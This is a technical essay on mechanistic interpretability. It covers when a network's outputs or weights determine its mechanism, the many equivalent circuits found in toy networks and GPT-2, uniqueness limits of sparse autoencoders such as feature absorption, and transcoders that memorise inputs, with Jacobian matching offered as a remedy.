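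One practical way to apply these lessons is to try to build a rival mechanism that gives the same outputs. For example, the previous section discussed the claim that a model first identifies the country and then recalls its capital. A series version of this network works out the country from the name of a city, then looks up the capital. A parallel version could also work out the country but use it for some other purpose, and get the capital directly from a table of cities. Both answer "Paris" for Lyon and are right about every other city, so their outputs can't show which mechanism the model uses. We can test the claim by finding the internal value that represents France and overwriting it with the one for Japan. If the answer changes to Tokyo, the capital depends on the country. If it remains Paris, the claim is wrong, however well the surrogate that suggested it matched the outputs.

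Researchers studying a network can run such a test, which economists usually cannot, and they have the even greater advantage of being able to read the original's weights. Knowing all the weights may still leave an identification problem.

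## Work out what stays undetermined when the weights are known

A researcher who has a network's weights can list every addition and multiplication the network performs on an input, so the arithmetic is fully determined. But more than one higher-level description may fit that arithmetic. Such a description specifies which groups of numbers to treat as one quantity, which parts carry out a given behaviour, and what algorithm those parts amount to. A surrogate is a proposed description of this kind.

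This would matter less if a network's outputs determined its weights, because a surrogate with the same outputs would then have to be the original network, perhaps written differently. Mathematicians have studied whether outputs determine weights since the early 1990s. Whether the weights determine a single description is a newer question, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### When outputs determine the weights

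Outputs never determine the weights completely. Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(2x-4).$$

Listing the neurons in the other order (a *permutation*) rearranges the weight matrices but leaves the function alone. And because $\text{ReLU}(2x-4) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$, we can halve what goes into the second neuron and double what comes out of it (a *scaling*). The result is

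$$f(x) = 10\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x),$$

and at $x=3$ both versions give 19. Neither change affects which inputs switch a neuron on, so for most purposes these are harmless normalisations. Networks that use the smooth function tanh have a sign flip in place of scaling, since $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$.

For tanh networks, these are essentially the only ambiguities. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended this to deep networks. It excludes special cases, such as zero weights and weights whose ratios are simple fractions, but almost every network meets its conditions. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) proved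 a similar result for networks with feedback loops. Under weak conditions, two such networks that behave the same way have the same number of neurons and, apart from sign flips, the same weights.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to recover many ReLU networks from queries alone. The graph of $f$ above is flat up to $x=0$, then has slope 3 up to $x=2$, then slope 13. The corners reveal two neurons that switch at 0 and 2, with strengths 3 and 10. With more inputs, each first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface. The surfaces of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier ones, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. The method recovered the first layer of small networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer in two-layer networks.

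Their proof requires that the function change at every switching surface, and that the surfaces of any two connected neurons cross somewhere. The second condition can fail. If one neuron is always off when the next one is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so no query can reveal that weight. Rolnick and Körding note that a network with random weights has a nonzero chance of having such extra ambiguities.

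*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that every architecture whose layers never get wider has at least one network whose outputs determine its weights up to permutation and scaling. This means that almost any network of the same architecture that agrees with it exactly on an open region of inputs has the same weights, apart from those two changes. The result is often misunderstood because the abstract describes permutation and scaling as the only changes to the weights that preserve the function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) points out that the theorem doesn't imply that typical networks are identifiable.

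### Why a surrogate falls outside these theorems

The theorems compare networks of the same type whose outputs are exactly equal. But a transcoder usually has far more features than the MLP has neurons, may use TopK or JumpReLU, and may add a linear path. Even the MLP it imitates doesn't meet Phuong and Lampert's width condition, because a transformer's MLP expands its input before shrinking it.

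Real surrogates also leave some error, so their outputs don't exactly match the original network's. Phuong and Lampert explicitly leave aside networks that are only close to each other in function, and such networks need not have similar weights.

A theorem that assumes agreement on a continuous region doesn't apply to agreement on a finite list of examples. For instance, if every input in the sample is positive, $x$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $|x|$ all give the same outputs. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc study when a finite sample is rich enough to rule out other weights, but only nearby ones.

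### Equal on every input, with different parts

Suppose we remove all these obstacles, so that the surrogate has no error on any input at all. The absolute value function shows that the mechanism can still differ:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x.$$

| | Two neurons | One neuron and a linear path |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ | $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$ |
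| Input 3 | $3 + 0 = 3$ | $6 - 3 = 3$ |
| Input $-3$ | $0 + 3 = 3$ | $0 + 3 = 3$ |
| Input 3, with $\text{ReLU}(x)$ switched off | 0 | $-3$ |

If the original is the two-neuron version, a skip transcoder with a single feature can match it with an FVU of zero. Someone reading that transcoder would wrongly conclude that no neuron in the layer responds specifically to negative numbers. No input can expose the mistake, but switching off $\text{ReLU}(x)$ does.

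One might object that the linear path makes this an unfair comparison. But the same trick works between networks of identical size. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair:

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y-2) + \text{ReLU}(-x-1) + \text{ReLU}(-y-1) - 6,$$
$$\text{ReLU}(-x-y+2) + \text{ReLU}(x+1) + \text{ReLU}(y+1) - 10.$$

Each neuron in one network is on where its counterpart in the other is off. At $x=3$, $y=1$, the first network outputs $-4$ with only its first neuron on, and the second outputs $-4$ with only its second and third on. The networks always agree because $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t) = t$. The three differences between counterparts therefore add up to $(x+y-2) + (-x-1) + (-y-1) = -4$, and the networks' constants cancel this total.

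Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of ambiguity beyond the obvious ones. The identity requires $x$ and $y$ to drop out of the sum by coincidence, and every network has others arbitrarily close to it with no such coincidence. Still, such cases are easy to miss. This example meets the conditions of a lemma in Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, that was supposed to rule them out.

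Networks that compute the same function can also differ in depth. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) gives a complete set of rules for turning any ReLU network into any other that computes the same function on inputs between 0 and 1, whatever their depths. The result excludes degenerate cases. For example, $\text{ReLU}(1-\text{ReLU}(1-x))$ and $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ both clip $x$ to the range from 0 to 1, but the first needs two hidden layers and the second needs one. Matching outputs therefore isn't enough to establish how many steps the original network takes.

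Gegenfurtner and colleagues also constructed networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. This is another reason to fit surrogates to internal values.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The discussion so far concerns two different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations a single network admits when we know its weights. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

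One of their two searches started from the network. They listed every *circuit* (a subset of the neurons and connections) and ran each one with everything else removed. In the XOR network, 85 circuits got every answer right. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fits its activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit.

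Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. To test each candidate, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the two outputs still matched. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways to assign their intermediate values to neurons.

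As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that make a network sparse.

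I would not put much weight on the totals.

Two of the 85 circuits may differ by a single useless connection, and a function with only four possible inputs leaves a lot of freedom in labelling neurons. It is harder to dismiss the result that two different algorithms both passed a perfect intervention test, because that result doesn't depend on how one counts.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

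Toy networks might be unusual, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same thing in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the main task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs. When every other connection is set to zero, the model must give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

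After one search found a circuit, a second search penalized reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet both are right 100% of the time. On eight other tasks, the overlap between such pairs ranged from 5% to 11%. The penalty doesn't fully explain the low overlap. In twenty searches that differed only in their random starting points, just 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

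This is strong evidence against calling any one of these circuits *the* mechanism, and Chen and colleagues conclude that each is one valid realisation among many. Their further claim that the circuits share no common core is doubtful, because eleven connections still appeared in all twenty circuits with the penalty on, whereas random selections of the same size would have practically none in common. Those eleven connections alone get over 90% of the answers right, and three of them get 86.7%. Without those three, the search found no circuit for the full task that scored above 80%.

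Chen and colleagues reply that good circuits without the three connections exist if one splits the task by the order of the names. But within each half, the right answer is always in the same position. A circuit could succeed in one half by favoring whichever name came first, without detecting which one was repeated.

The two circuits don't seem to be independent copies. Deleting the smaller one from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

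Some of the variety also comes from requiring circuits to reproduce little of the model's output. With another search method, the lowest overlap between runs was 6.4% when circuits only had to pick the right name, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter requirement rules out more candidates, but it still leaves circuits that differ substantially.

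### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

Even if descriptions aren't unique, one can still ask whether two models have the same ones. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test this without writing the descriptions down. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

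In practice, they make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's internal activations into another's. If the two models share an interpretation, a model should be no closer to its own variants than to the other model. The resulting score, *congruity*, is 1 when the models are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 when each model is always closer to its own variants.

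They checked it on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 against Pythia, another family of language models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This is as expected from earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

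The test has two weaknesses for judging surrogates. First, to make variants of a real model, we need to know which components don't matter, and we learn that from the same circuit searches that gave Chen and colleagues so many answers. Second, a transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, so if we compare activations after each layer, a good transcoder will probably score well even if it computes them differently.

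### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues present the argument that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. A similar argument came up when Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied in part that the explanations in question still supported prediction and control.

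The comparison with mechanics, though, overstates how closely two circuits match. Physicists can prove that the two formulations agree on every experiment they both cover. Two circuits in GPT-2 agree on the tested sentences when the rest of the network is switched off, but they may disagree under other conditions.

Controlling a behaviour also requires knowing about the other routes that can produce it. Removing any one of the three core connections from the full GPT-2 leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Someone who found the three-connection circuit and cut only one connection would therefore fail to disable the behaviour.

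A unique explanation is hard to get. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one explanation, and they ask why one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise different account. They see more promise in stricter causal standards that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

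How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. An intervention on the original network can settle whether changing a value changes the answer, even if many other descriptions fit. Claiming "this is how the model does it" or "the model has no other way of doing it" requires ruling out other explanations. A researcher making either claim should search as hard for a second explanation as for the first, for instance by penalising overlap between them as Chen and colleagues did, and report the parts that recur. In their twenty searches on GPT-2, that would have meant reporting eleven connections instead of about a thousand.

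## Check what a sparse autoencoder's training pins down

Many descriptions can fit a network's activations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find one with few active features. Finding a unique answer this way requires that a given dictionary allow only one sparse code for each activation vector, that the data allow only one dictionary, and that training find that dictionary and those codes. An SAE can fail any of these conditions even if it reconstructs the activations with little or no error.

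### When a dictionary allows only one sparse code

If we leave out the bias, an SAE represents a vector as $x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$. The dictionary has more features than $x$ has dimensions, so infinitely many codes $z$ give the same $x$. Take a two-dimensional space with three features: "blue" at $(1, 0)$, "square" at $(0, 1)$ and "blue square" at $(0.71, 0.71)$. The vector $(1, 1)$ is blue plus square, but it is also 1.41 times blue square, and this is its only code with a single feature. The vector $(2, 1)$ has no unique sparsest code, because 2 times blue plus square and blue plus 1.41 times blue square both give it using two features.

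Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give a general rule in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. Call a set of features dependent if some weighted sum of them, with every weight nonzero, equals zero. Suppose the smallest dependent set has $s$ features. If two different codes give the same $x$, their difference gives zero, so it must involve at least $s$ features. Two codes with fewer than $s/2$ features each have fewer than $s$ in total, so they can't give the same $x$. A code with fewer than $s/2$ features is therefore the unique sparsest code for its $x$. In the example $s = 3$, so the rule covers only codes with one feature.

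Finding $s$ means searching through combinations of features, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. It is much easier to compute the *mutual coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two features. Suppose $s$ features of length 1 are dependent, and scale the weights so that the largest is 1. That feature must then cancel the weighted sum of the other $s-1$, none of which has a weight above 1 in size. Taking the dot product of everything with that feature gives $1 \le (s-1)\mu$, so $s \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. A code with $k$ active features is therefore the unique sparsest one if

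$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

David Donoho and Michael Elad published this condition in 2003, and it is now used well beyond signal processing. *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, for example, applies it to breast cancer data with many more genes than patients. With $\mu = 0.1$, the condition covers up to 5 active features. Covering 50 would require $\mu$ below about 0.0101.

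Large dictionaries can't get that low. According to the Welch bound, which the survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* states, $n$ features in $m$ dimensions must have

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is 0.0325. The coherence condition then covers at most 15 active features, however the features are arranged, but SAEs of this size often use 40.

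Their codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It depends only on the worst pair of features in the dictionary. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that if the features are random directions, with probability 1 no set of 768 or fewer is linearly dependent. Any code with up to 384 features is then the unique sparsest one. But that guarantee assumes an exact reconstruction. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note that sparse codes are unstable under noise in general, and prove stability only for codes that are sparse enough in a dictionary with a favourable structure. An SAE's residual error has the same effect as noise, since quite different codes may fit $x$ to within that error.

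The network's own code also may not be the sparsest one. Even if the network encodes blue and square separately, the unique sparsest code for $(1, 1)$ is still "blue square".

### When the data allow only one dictionary

In practice nobody has the dictionary either. The theorems about learning it assume that activations are sums of a few true features, and address whether an SAE would find those features.

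In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the true features minimise an SAE's reconstruction error as the probability $S$ that each true feature is absent approaches 1. If the SAE has exactly as many features as there are true features, this solution is unique. This is because almost every input has at most one active feature when $S$ is close to 1, so nothing interferes with it. The proof assumes that each true feature is absent independently of the others and that no two have a positive overlap. It also assumes that the SAE has no bias or sparsity penalty, and that each of its features reads and writes in the same direction.

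That takes a lot of sparsity. If there are 200 features and each is present on 1% of inputs, about 69% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. That share falls to 1% only if each feature is present on one input in 10,000.

Away from this limit, things go wrong in two ways. Suppose two features point in opposite directions and have true values of 1.0 and 0.8. The vector holds only their difference, 0.2. The SAE assigns them values of 0.2 and 0 and rebuilds the vector perfectly. A better SAE couldn't recover the true values from this vector, because values of 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same one.

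Now suppose three features point 120 degrees apart, with true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE with the true directions gives the code 0.3, 0 and 0, and its reconstruction misses a quarter of the vector's squared length. A better code does exist here, because the three directions sum to zero. Subtracting 0.3 from every true value leaves the vector unchanged and gives the code 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which rebuilds it exactly. The dictionary is correct, but the encoder fails to find a good code.

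The three features above are a counterexample to another claim by Cui and colleagues, that the true features minimise the error at every level of sparsity when the directions form regular polygons. When two of the three features have the value 1, the SAE rebuilds only half of the vector, so slightly increasing all its weights lowers the average error. The examples still show what happens when an SAE of this kind has the right directions.

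In simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each SAE feature responded to fewer true features as sparsity increased, which fits the theory. Cui and colleagues also tried a remedy that gives less weight to errors in dimensions where many features mix. On the language model Pythia-160M, it raised an automated readability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across twelve layers. But nobody knows Pythia's true features, so we can't tell from the score whether the SAE recovered them.

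Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features to be active at once. They assume that each input contains at most a small fixed number of features, that features are reasonably strong when present, and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. They also assume that, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Under these assumptions there is a minimal set of features. Any other dictionary that meets the assumptions either reorders and rescales this set or splits some of its features into several that add up to the original, and the definition of identifiability allows such splitting.

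A further theorem shows that a simplified training method finds every feature if the true directions are random and the features are about equally common. The method sets each SAE feature's bias so that the feature fires at a target rate, instead of penalising activations. The theorem requires a very large SAE, with about a million SAE features per true feature when each input has three equally strong features and the target rate is 1%. In simulations, three or fewer per true feature were enough. The requirement is so much higher because the proof treats SAE features as learning independently, while real training discourages duplicates.

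The limit on co-occurrence is harder to dismiss. In simulations with 256 features, where the limit is 1/16, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. With a million features, the limit would be one in a thousand, and texts that mention Paris mention France far more often than that. Chen, Sheen and colleagues also trained SAEs with 66,000 features on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. A practical version of their method matched TopK's trade-off between error and sparsity and found more repeatable features, though repeatable features may not be the true ones.

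### Why the usual encoder can miss the right code

Most SAE encoders multiply the input by a matrix once and apply a threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) argues that this near-linear encoder is too simple to solve the sparse-coding problem in general, as in the example with three directions. Classical uniqueness results are about solutions to that problem, so they don't apply to the codes an ordinary SAE produces.

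The paper calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Near identifiability is a prerequisite for finding the true features, but the definition doesn't mention them, so two runs can agree and both be wrong.

Nelson and colleagues first construct a dictionary for which two encoders have the same error but activate different features, much as the vector $(2, 1)$ had two codes. A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable codes. They then prove that two SAEs must nearly agree under four conditions:

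- Both have low error on almost all inputs.
- The features active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Features occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The activations of features that appear together vary freely.

The disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. After the paper was accepted, the team translated the proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found that their original version of the last condition was too weak. The published proof uses a stronger one.

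They also changed the SAE's design in three steps. First, they allowed negative activations, so that one feature can cover a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty on overlap between features that are likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the encoder with one that runs five times and feeds its current code back in, which lets it correct for overlaps. Every SAE had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, and those for Pythia-160M had 40 active at once. "Agreement" in the table is the number of features active in both of two runs, divided by the number active in either.

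| | Synthetic data: error | Synthetic data: agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

The synthetic results support the argument about encoders. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.91 when a slower, standard sparse-coding algorithm was used in place of the encoder with the dictionaries from the second row, so those dictionaries were already good and the encoder was limiting agreement. The comparison with TopK is less fair because the synthetic features take negative values, so TopK needs two features to represent each synthetic feature.

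On Pythia, by contrast, the version with the lowest error also had the lowest agreement between runs, and no version beat TopK on both measures. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in poor solutions. It is also possible that Pythia's activations aren't sums of 40 features from a list of 4,096, in which case there is no correct dictionary of that size for the runs to agree on.

### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

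Even with perfect optimisation, the loss itself can favour misleading features. The simplest case is *shrinkage*. Suppose a feature's true activation is 1 and the L1 penalty has a coefficient of 0.2. Training then minimises $(1-z)^2 + 0.2z$, and the best value is $z = 0.9$. The penalty lowers every feature's activation by 0.1 and sets any activation below 0.1 to zero. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage because they don't penalise the size of an activation. They don't remove the shrinkage in Cui and colleagues' examples, which comes from overlap between features and occurs even without a penalty.

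Nested concepts cause a subtler problem. Suppose a network writes a direction $a$ whenever a text is about an animal, and adds a perpendicular direction $d$ if the animal is a dog. Half of the animal texts are about dogs. Two dictionaries rebuild all the activations exactly:

| Dictionary | Active on other animals | Active on dogs | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $d$ | $a$ | $a$ and $d$ | 1.5 |
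| $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ | $a$ | $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 |

Training favors the dictionary in the lower row because it uses fewer features. Its L1 penalty is also lower, since the activations on a dog text add up to 1.41 instead of 2. The encoder can easily keep the "animal" feature off for dogs by reading the direction $a - d$, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

This is *feature absorption*. On dog texts, the "dog" feature also represents "animal", so the "animal" feature doesn't fire. A researcher who looked at the texts where the "animal" feature does fire would reasonably give it that label, but it would miss every dog text if used to detect animal texts.

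*Feature splitting* shows up when we compare SAEs of different sizes. An SAE with room for only one feature here would learn a compromise direction that fires on all animals, while a larger one would split it into dogs and other animals. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites an earlier example in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting is fairly harmless if the labels are accurate. In the animal example, the same dictionary counts as splitting if we label the first feature "animals other than dogs", and misleads us only if we label it "animal".

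More text won't show which dictionary is right, because $d$ never appears without $a$. The recovery theorems don't settle it either. The dictionary with $a$ and $d$ violates Chen, Sheen and colleagues' limit on co-occurrence, since every dog is an animal. The dictionary with absorption violates their requirement that features be nearly perpendicular, since its two features have a cosine of 0.71. Nelson and colleagues' conditions rule out the dictionary with $a$ and $d$ but not the one with absorption, so separate training runs might reliably agree on the one with absorption.

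### Whether the features are canonical units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would converge on the network's real building blocks. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on eight SAEs of different sizes trained on one layer of GPT-2.

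To test completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the feature duplicated it. They found many features of both kinds. For example, the 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in the 768-feature SAE. By their similarity threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features had no counterpart in the smaller SAE.

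The mean squared error also fell each time the dictionary doubled in size, from 2.72 at 768 features to 1.14 at 98,304, so the dictionary never looked complete. A feature's absence from an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

To test whether features could be broken into smaller parts, they trained a second SAE on the writing directions of a first one with 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of the pieces, it picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

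This is good evidence that many features in large SAEs are partly combinations, as we would expect if training rewards "blue square" over "blue" and "square". But it doesn't show that they are only combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may well contain something specific to Einstein. And even if a direction breaks down neatly, the network could still read it as a unit.

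Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes of SAE and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible advice for building a detector or steering the model, but researchers who want to know which quantities the network computes will get a list of features that partly reflects their own choice of size.

### What a good SAE establishes

Either dictionary in the animal example can be used to describe what the activations contain, at least on inputs like those in the training data. Both support the claim that the activations distinguish dogs from other animals.

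Neither shows how the network uses that information, since an SAE's training never involves the next layer. Suppose the next layer responds only to $a$, and a researcher with the absorbed dictionary switches off the "dog" feature on a text about a dog. The next layer's response vanishes because the "dog" feature carried $a$ as well as $d$, but the researcher would naturally conclude that the layer responds to dogs. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to change the original network's activations along $a$ and $d$ separately, and nothing in the SAE's list of features suggests $d$ as a direction to try.

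## Check what a transcoder's training rewards

A transcoder, unlike an SAE, learns to imitate a step of the network's computation, but its loss rewards only matching the MLP's output with few active features. It can therefore learn a method that the original network doesn't use, if that method is about as accurate and needs fewer active features. This happens even in toy networks whose mechanism we know, both within a single layer and across layers.

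### Memorising a point that the original doesn't single out

Olah's toy problem is a layer that takes the absolute value of every number in a list, using two neurons for each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each number in the training inputs is either zero or a random value between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs easily finds the right solution, with one feature for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side.

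Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, turn up again and again. When it made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(k\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $k$ and $b$ are learned constants. This feature fires on $p$ and writes $p$. The original has nothing of the kind, since it treats $p$ like any other list. The ordinary features for the first three numbers changed too, rotating so that they stay off when the input is $p$.

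To see why this lowers the training loss, take $k = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$ the dot product is 3, so the feature has activation 1 and writes $(1, 1, 1)$, which is correct. On other inputs it fires only if the first three numbers add up to more than 2. If each number is nonzero 10% of the time, that happens about once in 48,000 inputs. The correct solution needs three active features on $p$ and the memorising solution needs one. If each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss and a share $r$ of the training inputs are $p$, memorising lowers the average loss per input by $2\lambda r$.

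Memorising $p$ can also cause errors on other inputs, because the ordinary features must now stay off on $p$. The feature for $x_1$ could do this by reading $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$, which is 0 on $p$ and still correct when only $x_1$ is nonzero. But if $x_2 = -0.5$ and the other numbers are zero, it fires at 0.25 when it should be off. Memorising lowers the total loss only if the reduction on $p$ outweighs such errors, and that reduction depends on $\lambda$ times $r$. This agrees with Olah's finding, from varying both, that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined whether memorising features formed.

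The transcoder matches the original exactly on $p$ but not on nearby inputs. If we change the third number from 1 to 0, the original returns $(1, 1, 0)$. With the weights above, the memorising feature switches off and the rotated features supply only $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Such inputs are so rare in the training data that the error hardly affects the loss.

Language models do memorise some texts, and a memorising feature is the right description in those cases. But a text that recurs in the original's training data is likely to recur in the transcoder's as well, so we can't tell from a feature that fires only on a famous speech which of the two models memorised the speech. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's training text would lower $r$, although different texts can still produce nearly the same activations.

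Arithmetic may be a less extreme case of the same preference for narrow features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report from five organisations, cites evidence that transformers place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. Transcoders trained on such models instead yield "lookup table" features, each for a particular combination of inputs. The report attributes this to training that preserves the information in the activations but not their geometry. These features could be describing the right mechanism clumsily or describing the wrong one, and the features alone aren't enough to determine which.

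Olah counters that each transcoder must match the original network's true state at its own layer. In a deep network, this requirement rules out many wrong mechanisms, but it doesn't rule out the memorising feature, because that feature operates entirely within one step.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so it records how each output would respond to a small nudge. For the first three numbers, at the input $p$, the two Jacobians are

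$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

taking only the memorising feature as active in the transcoder. In the original, a nudge to the third input moves the third output and nothing else. In the transcoder it moves all three. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the difference to the training loss:

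$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2.$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Here six entries differ by 1, so it equals 6. Computing it directly takes a lot of computation, because a layer with 768 inputs and outputs has a Jacobian with about 590,000 entries for every token. The right side avoids this by averaging over random vectors $v$, with a constant $K$ that depends on their scale. If the entries of $v$ are $1$ or $-1$ at random, $K$ is 1. In the example, two of the eight possible vectors, including $(1,1,1)$, give 12, and the other six, including $(1,1,-1)$, give 4, so the average is 6. Training can use a few random vectors at a time, and ordinary backpropagation software computes the products without building either matrix.

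In the toy problem, the penalty got rid of the memorising feature. The features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

Training can also match the Jacobian without fixing the mechanism. For example, a feature $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.9)$ whose activation is multiplied by 0.01 at the output adds only 0.001 to the output at $x = 1$, but its slope there is 1. A few features like this could repair the Jacobian at the training points while adding very little to an L1 penalty. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call this gradient masking. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps considerably, because it comes closer to counting active features, and suggests also penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

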